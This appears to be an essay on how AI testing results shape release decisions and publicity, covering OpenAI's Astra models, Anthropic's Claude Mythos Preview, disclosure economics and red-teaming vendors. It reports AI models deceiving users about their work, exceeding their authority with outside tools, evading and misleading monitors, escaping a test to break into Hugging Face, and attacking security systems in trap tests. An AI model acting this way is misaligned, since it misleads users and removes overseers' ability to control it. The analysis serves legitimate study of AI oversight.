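In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra because of its test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that, after internal evaluations, the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, expanded its testing and told the White House that the release would be late.

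OpenAI had defined "Critical" beforehand in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

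Astra first scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. The score was hard to interpret because Astra might have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

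Human experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Under the rating, OpenAI could release Astra only with stronger safeguards in place. The company trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September, about four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

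Another finding did not delay the launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI pointed out that this evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That is a fair reason to think the immediate danger is small, but good results on other tests are less reassuring if the model is also better at concealing bad behaviour.

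### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had cancelled the launch after researchers raised concerns during internal testing.

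Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also exceeded its authority, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. The two faults are worse together because a user who gets a false report may never learn that the model exceeded its authority.

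*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes a statement in which Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont described the release as delayed, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. Both are partly right, because OpenAI abandoned this version but planned to build later ones on the same base model.

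The decision fits what OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update. A bad result on deception helped to stop a launch in 2026, whereas in 2025 such a result was treated as something to track. The testers also had a stronger case than their predecessors because they could name two faults and show that an earlier model did better on both.

It is unclear who made either decision. *Path to Astra* uses "we" throughout, and Jain explained the September decision but may not have made it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

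Most of the outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* approved of the halt. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone would debate the matter, since nobody would let a carmaker sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. He also said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

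Fazl Barez of Oxford's AI governance initiative welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to learn how companies make such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not fix the underlying fault. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and asked for government-led regulation.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that no private company should make such decisions alone. Jackson pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had just published worrying results for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, though it often seemed to detect the simulation. In OpenAI's own tests, it had behaved better than GPT-5.6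 Sol. Both results may be correct, since different scenarios can produce different results, but the conflict makes "no worse than its predecessor" a doubtful standard for the next release.

### Tests or public incidents?

Both decisions came during a run of embarrassing incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that in late September OpenAI disclosed more unauthorised activity by its agents, including access to government websites, and paused training for the second time in three months. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra within days of that pause, the day before AI executives were due at the White House.

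The incidents clearly caused some of the slowdown. OpenAI has said that it paused part of its training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack to strengthen security. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), surprising behaviour in recent tests was forcing AI companies to rethink some of their safety assumptions.

But the incidents cannot explain everything. GPT-6 Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, and the definition of "Critical" did not mention scandals. OpenAI also released Astra less than two months after the attack, so it had not stopped launching models in general, but it withheld the model that had done worse in tests.

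Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also hurt OpenAI's business. The company had to drop the model the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic and that investors seemed to dislike talk of safety problems. This harm makes it less likely that OpenAI withheld the model only to impress people.

An invented example shows how a test and a scandal can together affect a release decision. Withholding a model costs a company $20 million. Before a run of public incidents, the company thinks a model with a certain fault has a 10 per cent chance of causing a scandal that costs $100 million. Afterwards, with regulators and customers alert, it puts the chance at 20 per cent and the cost at $200 million. Without a test, it believes there is a one-in-five chance that this model has the fault.

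| | Expected loss with no test | Expected loss once a test has shown the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incidents | 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| After the incidents | 0.2 × 0.2 × 200 = 8 | 0.2 × 200 = 40 |

The expected loss exceeds 20, and the company withholds the model, only when there are both a bad test result and recent incidents. If OpenAI reasoned this way, its testers determined which model it would withhold, and the scandals made withholding it worthwhile. The same finding might then have less effect in a year with fewer scandals.

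The incidents also influenced what OpenAI tested. It turned the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack into a trap, to see whether a model that could not solve its task would attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

A decision about public release comes too late to prevent harm during development. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside AI companies had not necessarily been through much safety testing. Gioino reported that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model had to pass this test before staff could use it.

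### The risk of speaking up

Findings often need someone to argue for them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. It calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for new practices that their employers had endorsed in public but not built into ordinary work.

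The interviewees described companies that organised work around product launches and rewarded staff for measurable results. Someone who raises a concern in such a company threatens a launch date that colleagues' bonuses and promotions may depend on. If the company acts on the concern and nothing goes wrong, nobody can prove that the warning prevented anything.

Ali and colleagues concluded that the risk of raising a problem falls on the individual, and most heavily on people from marginalised groups. Their study covers ethics staff in general, not red teamers, and 25 interviews cannot show how often companies punish people for speaking up. But even a tester who has never seen anyone punished may decide that "slightly off" is a safer phrase than "do not launch". The specialists who tested GPT-4o may simply have had a vague impression, and nothing suggests that they were afraid. Still, executives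 cannot tell a weak doubt from a strong one that somebody has toned down.

A company can reduce this risk by requiring every tester to answer "Would you release this?" and sending the answers to the decision-makers unedited. Testers then don't have to raise objections unprompted and risk seeming difficult.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

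Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. The OpenAI employees made a similar complaint about executives who set aside staff worries about monitoring to keep to release dates.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. As Mills reported the replies, neither company disputed that the models were hard to control. The sources were anonymous, and "many" employees could be a small share of two large workforces, so the report is better evidence of a serious dispute than of what most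 staff believe.

One proposal under debate is for companies to keep their most powerful models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse of those models, but it would also remove the release decision, which is often when a company must examine its test results and publish some of them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

### Who has the authority to stop a release

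What happens to a serious finding also depends on who has the power to say no. Companies use four main arrangements, often in combination.

| Arrangement | What a serious finding does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Informs the people who want to launch | They can ignore it or edit it |
| Release committee | Has to persuade a group of senior staff | Most members may want the launch |
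| Board with final approval | Can lead directors to overrule the executives | Directors see mainly what executives show them |
| Fixed threshold | Triggers a response agreed beforehand | It covers only harms that someone foresaw and can measure |

Google's reviewers could only give advice, and Gennai's account suggests that they could not advise on whether to launch. This arrangement works well for minor flaws, because a product team would get little done if every tester could stop its work. But when a flaw is serious, the arrangement leaves the decision to the people who lose most from a delay.

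A committee makes it harder for one manager to suppress a finding, but it may not include anyone whose main responsibility is safety. Gennai said that a group of leaders approved Bard, and these leaders came from product, research and business. A committee also doesn't help if staff can bypass it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

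Directors are less involved in the launch and can overrule the chief executive. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But directors work part-time and rely on briefings from management. If managers have softened a finding, directors will see only the softened version unless they can question the testers themselves. Directors also answer to investors, though they may take a longer view than a manager with a launch next month.

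A fixed threshold helps because people agree to it before they know which product it will delay. When Astra's test results came in, OpenAI's staff did not have to debate whether such hacking abilities justified stronger safeguards, because the framework already required them. Testers did not have to prove the danger first, because a finding that "we cannot rule out" it was enough to start the slowdown.

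Even so, people have to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI made both judgements internally. A developer can also rewrite its threshold, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a commitment to pause training in some circumstances. OpenAI had no threshold for sycophancy, so its thresholds would not have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update.

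A rule for unexplained doubts would cover part of this gap. For example, if two experienced testers independently think that a model is behaving oddly, the company could hold the launch for three days while the testers try to work out why. Someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch would then decide whether to release the model. The rule would cause some pointless delays, but the company could keep them short and record how often the testers turned out to be right.

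## How test findings become publicity

Companies and testers also publish findings, for four main purposes beyond informing the release decision. These purposes affect what announcements include and omit.

| Purpose | What they publish | What they tend to leave out | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a product is safe | Refusal rates, comparisons with an older model | Tests that went badly, harms nobody tested for | The developer, and customers if the results are complete |
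| Showing that a model is powerful | Dangerous feats, such as breaking into software | Failed attempts, human help, what older models could already do | The developer, and defenders who get a warning |
| Selling security services | High success rates for attacks | Whether the flaw matters to the buyer, how well the vendor's own defence holds up | The vendor |
| Attracting attention | One bizarre or funny output | How many tries it took | Whoever posts it, and sometimes the developer |

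One announcement can serve several purposes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it published both the hacking results that led to the model's "Critical" rating and the refusal rate that helped to justify selling it. A failure can also be good publicity if it is funny enough. In the weather-software case, leaders hoped to promote the product with its own false disaster reports. A screenshot of such a report doesn't show how many attempts the tester needed to produce it.

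### Selective disclosure

When publication is voluntary, a company can report the tests that went well and omit the rest. Ren and colleagues note that reputational risk gives organisations a strong reason not to disclose red-teaming results. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) compares AI with food labelling, where makers of healthy products tend to volunteer nutritional information and makers of unhealthy ones often don't. An AI supplier can likewise advertise its best benchmark scores and under-report safety risks, which can create a false impression even if every published figure is true.

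Economists have a classic argument that this should not work. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces it to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose every company has put its product through the same safety test, with scores from 1 to 5, all equally common. A company can prove its score or keep quiet, but it cannot lie. If buyers know a product's score, they value it at that score. Otherwise, they value it at the average score of the silent companies.

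If every company kept quiet, buyers would value each product at 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The silent companies would then have scores of 1 to 3, which average 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. That would leave the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so the 2s would publish. In the end only the companies with the worst score would keep quiet, so buyers would know that any silent company had the worst score. Economists call this unravelling.

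The argument depends on buyers knowing that a result exists, and in Polinsky and Shavell's model they can't be sure one does. Suppose that half the companies never ran the test, and that their products are just as good on average, so worth 3. Buyers can't tell these companies from those that scored a 1 or a 2 and kept quiet. The average product in the silent group is worth (0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.7, or about 2.6. A company with a 3 still publishes, but a company with a 2 does better by keeping quiet, and buyers treat even the worst product on the market as slightly below average.

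With generative AI, outsiders usually know that a developer has tested its model but not which tests it ran. A developer that runs 20 tests and fails 8 can publish the same 12 passes as one that runs only 12 and passes them all. Outsiders who don't know there were 20 tests can't hold the missing results against the first developer. If developers published their lists of tests before running them, a gap in the results would look suspicious, though a developer could still choose easy tests for the list.

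A developer may also announce that experts have reviewed its model without publishing what they found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) grants that this option makes developers more willing to take part and at least lets the public know that the review happened. But readers can't tell from such an announcement whether the reviewers found a serious problem or whether the developer fixed it.

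### What Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview

Test results that show a model is dangerously capable can also be good publicity. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that the company would not offer it to the general public.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own testers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn them into working attacks. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model in about a paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work. The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash machines remotely. In a separate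 test on flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out the terms of the restricted release. Large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, could use the model to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

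In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to the large increase in the model's capabilities. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into attacks and combine them into a complete break-in. More than 99 per cent of the flaws Carlini and colleagues had found were still unrepaired, and they wanted defenders to have time to repair important systems before other models with similar abilities became widely available.

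### The accusation of "fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which sells competing models, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) treats this as a natural way for a competitor to read a safety warning. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, had already accused Anthropic of timing alarming safety studies to coincide with its model launches, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *Is Anthropic’s “Too Dangerous to Release” Claim Just Brilliant AI Safety Marketing*.

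The charge grew louder in June, when Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was now more confident in its safeguards, which block risky requests about subjects such as biology and hacking and usually pass them to a weaker model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle".

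Marcus pointed out that some of the same people had been involved in a similar episode in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive text. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. Critics accused the company of hype. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. The caution may have been sincere, even though GPT-2 looks harmless today, because nobody had much experience of such models and waiting nine months was an easy way to get some.

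Anthropic had commercial reasons to look advanced in 2026. It filed to sell shares to the public during the same six months (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*). A bank that reads that a model can break into any major operating system may also want to be among the first to use it.

The warnings also harmed Anthropic. From June until July, the US government barred foreign nationals from using its latest models, and critics said that Anthropic had helped to cause the ban. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) carried a Financial Times word count of Anthropic's and OpenAI's public statements that year. About five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. The count doesn't show whether Anthropic meant its warnings, and a marketing campaign can backfire. Still, the risk of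 provoking a ban is some reason to doubt that the warnings were a way to sell a product.

Amodei addressed the broader complaint in August, in remarks that Willison (2026) quoted. He agreed that the public viewed AI negatively, but attributed this more to a long-standing distrust of companies and governments than to anyone's warnings. He also doubted that a glossy, positive campaign would win people back.

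### What the evidence supported

If a model really is better at hacking than any other, an accurate warning about it will also advertise it. Anthropic's motives therefore do not show whether its findings were true, and the findings need checking separately.

The fullest check of Anthropic's claims about Mythos is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reviewed the public evidence in June. It treats finding a flaw and building an attack that uses it as separate skills, because Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

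Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models build attacks. It found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI traced part of this disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Several testers had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one.

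The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic was paying for extensive searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

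The least flattering result came from curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools, but those tools had already searched the code, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that its main advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

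Anthropic's most eye-catching number, the thousands of flaws, was therefore weaker evidence of a large advance than the drier comparison on Firefox. The number was easier for journalists to report, though, because it fits in a headline and the Firefox result takes a paragraph to explain.

### How to tell candour from promotion

Readers can't observe a company's motives, but they can check four things about an announcement:

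- Methods: has the company described the test well enough for somebody else to repeat it?
- Failures: does it report what the model could not do, and how many attempts it made?
- Outside confirmation: have people with no stake in the result tested the same version?
- Costly action: has the company given up something that it would have kept if it did not believe its own warning?

Anthropic's methods were simple and Carlini and colleagues described them clearly, but few people could repeat the tests without the model, and most of the flaws had to stay secret until someone repaired them. The testers partly solved this with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a document that change if the document changes. Anthropic published the codes in April and promised to publish the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw, so that anyone could check that it had not altered them. The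 hashes can prove what Anthropic had written down by April, but not that the documents are correct or a fair sample.

Carlini and colleagues also reported some failures, including one in which the model found a flaw in software that keeps customers' programs separate on shared computers but could not turn it into a working attack. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but they noted that this figure made sense only in hindsight, because the whole search took a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000. A company interested only in publicity would have reported only the $50 figure.

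The total of thousands deserves more caution because it is based mostly on the model's own ratings of how serious each flaw was. Human experts had checked 198 reports and given exactly the same rating as the model in 89 per cent of them, but Anthropic sent the experts the flaws it considered most serious first, so the 198 may not represent the rest.

In April, Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos for themselves. Most could not, but the AI Security Institute, a British government body, did. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The evaluation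 therefore supports the claim of a leap in capability, but not the most alarming version of that claim.

Amodei argued in October that Anthropic had had models of this class since February but kept them from general release until June, and that in doing so "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among nine decisions that Amodei said had cost the company business but made AI safer. The estimate is Amodei's own, and he was answering a critic. But the same article mentions that by October, according to Anthropic, a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at building attacks. If so, Anthropic gave up about half of its lead over that rival by restricting the release. That is a lot to give up for publicity, though the company also gained large customers during those months.

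### When a warning speeds up a rival

Competitors who hear a warning that an AI model is dangerous also learn that somebody has built it. Ding's economic model shows how this can make the warning less useful to everyone else.

A company that finds proof of a danger must decide whether to publish it. If it publishes, defenders make repairs, which reduces the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. The warning gives the rival a reason to be cautious, because the danger is real, and a reason to hurry, because the company that published it is probably ahead. A company with a big lead loses most when a rival hurries, so it publishes less often.

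An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. In it, 60 per cent of the companies that find the danger are far ahead. The rival gains from hurrying only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the company is far ahead. If the rival hurries, this lowers the company's payoff by 4 if the company is far ahead and by 2 if it is not. Preparing a warning lowers the company's payoff by anything from 0 to 20.

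| Benefit to the company from warning | Companies that warn | Chance that the rival hurries after a warning | Cases with both a warning and a hurrying rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 6% |
| 6 | 18% | 75% | 13.5% |

When the benefit rises by half, the number of warnings also rises by half, but the number of times a warning sets off a race more than doubles. In both rows, half of the companies that warn are far ahead. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see more of them, from the same mix of companies, and might miss the faster race.

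Ding proves that if a company gains from a warning only because it reduces the risk of an accident, voluntary warnings make an accident less likely overall, even though some rivals hurry. The company shares the risk, so it would not issue a warning that raised it. This guarantee no longer holds if the company also receives a reward from outside. Ding is thinking mainly of subsidies, but new customers attracted by a frightening announcement would have the same effect. A company could then profit from a warning even if provoking rivals added more danger than the repairs removed.

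In the model, the warning gives no direct information about how good the company's technology is, whereas Anthropic published benchmark scores alongside its warning. Ding also accepts that public records cannot show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. But rivals do respond to signs of progress. OpenAI has said it started work on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

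### Vendors that sell both the attack and the defence

Security companies make money from findings more directly. Many sell both automated red teaming, in which one AI model writes attacks on another, and guardrails, which are filters that are supposed to block such attacks. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is partly speculative. The vendor gets a company's chatbot to produce hate speech and bad advice, which alarms the head of security. The vendor then offers a guardrail that it says will stop almost all attacks.

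Schulhoff, who ran a large competition in attacking language models, thinks the buyer learns almost nothing from the test, because automated attacks succeed against every current model. He also thinks the guardrails look better than they are, because vendors usually test them on a fixed set of prompts that people wrote to attack other models. He and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic broke every defence they tested by using attacks that adapted to each one.

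Even an honest claim to stop 99 per cent of attacks may not mean much, because an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts will probably still get through. Vendors can reply that few attackers get 300 attempts. If the system suspends an account after five, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 5 per cent, until they open another account. Schulhoff says guardrails did not discourage people in his live contests, but contestants had come to break the defences, and a bored customer may give up sooner.

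Vendors can also argue that whoever found a flaw is well placed to fix it, and that a partial defence is better than none. Schulhoff partly agrees. He thinks monitoring and help with compliance are useful, and that a filter can work for one narrow purpose, such as stopping a chatbot from discussing competitors. He also wants companies to test the connections between a model and other software, where an attacker might hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant forward private messages.

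But he tells companies that attackers pose little risk to a chatbot without access to private data, because anyone who wants harmful text can get it elsewhere. He is mostly right about the harm to the world, but he ignores the harm to the company's reputation, which Microsoft suffered when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages.

Schulhoff has something to sell too. His businesses offer courses, a certification exam and private red-teaming engagements, which he advertises at the end of the article, shortly after advising companies to hire or train an expert. He has also added a note admitting that he misdescribed one of the defences he criticised. But he tells most companies that they don't need to test their chatbots, which he would be unlikely to do if he only wanted to sell more tests.

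A vendor that sells both red teaming and guardrails benefits from alarming test results before it sells a guardrail and reassuring results afterwards. The buyer can remove much of this conflict of interest by paying a different company to run the second test, with attacks designed for that guardrail.

### Public red teaming at DEF CON

Public contests at the security conference DEF CON have given their organisers evidence and publicity rather than sales. Nearly 500 people tested AI models at one of these events, which showed that even newcomers could find flaws. The conference then published its first "Hackers' Almanack" with the University of Chicago's Cyber Policy Initiative. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* covered the report in February 2025 and spread the organisers' ideas for reform well beyond the conference.

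Their conclusions were critical of the kind of event they had held. Sven Cattell, who leads the conference's AI Village, said that "public red teaming an AI model is not possible", because developers' documentation was too fragmented to show what the models were supposed to do. For example, a tester who gets a chatbot to write a violent story has found a flaw only if the developer meant the chatbot to refuse.

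The researchers wanted a system like Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a register that has given known software flaws standard identifiers since 1999. The register also makes publicity easier to check. Epoch AI could compare the flaws recorded before and after Mythos Preview because software companies report flaws to the register. Nobody can make that comparison for harmful chatbot answers, so a developer, a vendor and a contest organiser can each announce a large total without anyone knowing how many of the flaws are duplicates.

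### What publicity can pay for

Publicity can make a company willing to pay for tests and repairs that would not otherwise be worth the money. Maintainers of free software rarely have the budget for a long search by an expensive model. Before the launch, Anthropic's testers spent roughly $10,000 searching FFmpeg, a video program that almost every major video service relies on, and found several flaws, including a 16-year-old one that the maintainers repaired. That repair makes everyone who uses the software safer, regardless of what Anthropic gained from the announcement. The credits and donations that Anthropic announced in April were meant to pay for more such work.

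Other testers also learn from published findings. Schulhoff's contest produced more than 600,000 attacks, which he says researchers at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have cited. When a company repairs its own system and then publishes the attack, others can check theirs. Publicity can also get a known flaw repaired. For example, Microsoft blocked several prompts in Copilot Designer within two days of CNBC's story.

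Money and attention tend to go to findings that are easy to dramatise, such as a 27-year-old flaw in a famously secure system. A chatbot that occasionally tells people with chest pains to lie down and wait is a poor story until somebody dies, so a company that wants publicity has much less reason to pay people to look for such failures.

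## How rules and commitments produce thorough testing or the bare minimum

A rule can make a company look for failures that would earn it no publicity. But the company may stop once it has looked for the ones the rule names.

Ren and colleagues call it organisational mediocracy when a company fixes only enough to escape punishment or notice. Their clearest example is P3, the e-commerce engineer who thought market leaders could spare more for security. She said safety violations were common in her industry and regulators were unlikely to single out her company, so it put its shareholders first. It would not be the least compliant company, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least." She believed that the second worst company still escapes attention and that the safest one gives its customers a worse experience.

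P3's reasoning works only if the regulator punishes just the worst offender. A company then has to do better than only one rival, however bad that rival is, and if every company reasons this way, standards can fall across the industry. The fall is limited because companies can't see each other's test results, so a company that wants to be second worst has to leave itself some margin. A regulator could also stop it by punishing every company below a fixed level. P3 was talking about compliance in general, with some irony, and did not describe a particular finding that her company ignored.

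### Testing from a list

Lists of banned words show how a rule can narrow a test. P10, one of the four testers who divided up keywords at a social media platform, looked for banned words. P13, the outside expert who tested a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion online. His team wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. His manager wanted the team to be imaginative, but on this task they could be imaginative only about how to draw out a listed term.

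A manager can budget for a checklist, an inspector can check that somebody has worked through it, and testers can repeat it after every update. But a checklist that looks for banned words can miss dangerous medical advice that contains none of them, and can flag an answer that uses a banned word while condemning what it stands for.

An invented example shows how an official list of flaws can increase testing and narrow it at the same time. A hundred companies each have a product with one serious flaw, and 40 of the flaws are of a kind on the list. With no rule, 30 companies run open-ended tests, each with an even chance of finding the flaw. They find 15 flaws on average, 6 listed and 9 unlisted. A rule then makes all 100 companies test from the list instead, which catches 80 per cent of the listed flaws but only 5 per cent of the others. They now find 35 flaws on average, 32 listed and 3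 unlisted. The rule more than doubles the number of flaws found, but it leaves people exposed to the unlisted kind worse off.

Those people are often a particular group of users. P6, who manages an AI product for schools, said his team described content as "not good" rather than "harmful" so that it could also test for material that would mislead a child. A list of forbidden terms would miss most of that material. Few testers in the study drew on user research, and when Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were protecting, the answers were vague, such as "only consumers". P7's company recruited ordinary users as testers, but it chose aggressive ones to play attackers. They may be good at breaking a system but are unlikely to show how it could confuse an elderly person who trusts it.

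Two other participants described standards that were harder to meet in name only. P14, an engineer at the company developing the therapy AI, said his team saw arranging counsellors for distressed test users as a duty, partly because the AI alone was not enough for people with severe problems. He did not mention any rule requiring it. The duty was easy to feel because staff knew which users were in distress. Ren and colleagues do not report whether the company planned the same help for customers after launch.

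P11's virtual try-on app had to meet Apple's App Store standard. The team simulated crowds of users sending conflicting commands and tricky questions, and tested the app on weak network connections. Apple's standard was also a minimum, and probably had more to do with whether the app worked than with subtle harms. But Apple could keep the app out of its store, and nobody at P11's company could persuade it otherwise. P3, by contrast, expected no consequences as long as somebody else was worse.

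### China

China's rules come closest to requiring tests from a set list. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in July 2023, cover services offered to the public, but not research or tools that a business uses internally. According to an article on Mondaq, Article 17 requires a security assessment of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

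China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, explained how to carry out this assessment in March 2024, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Providers use TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* to assess themselves, and the authorities refer to it when judging a service. The Standardization Administration of China later issued a national standard with the same title (2025), which took effect that November.

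Tech Jack Solutions, which publishes compliance guides, describes the 2025 standard as recommended rather than mandatory. By its account, the standard lists 31 risk categories and calls for at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions. P13's list was less than half that long, though it is unclear whether any such standard applied to his project.

These numbers make it hard for a provider to present an afternoon of casual prompting as an assessment. But 2,000 questions across 31 categories average about 65 per category, and if a failure appears once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks each question once has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing it. The minimum therefore does more to control the amount of testing than its thoroughness.

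### The United States under Executive Order 14110

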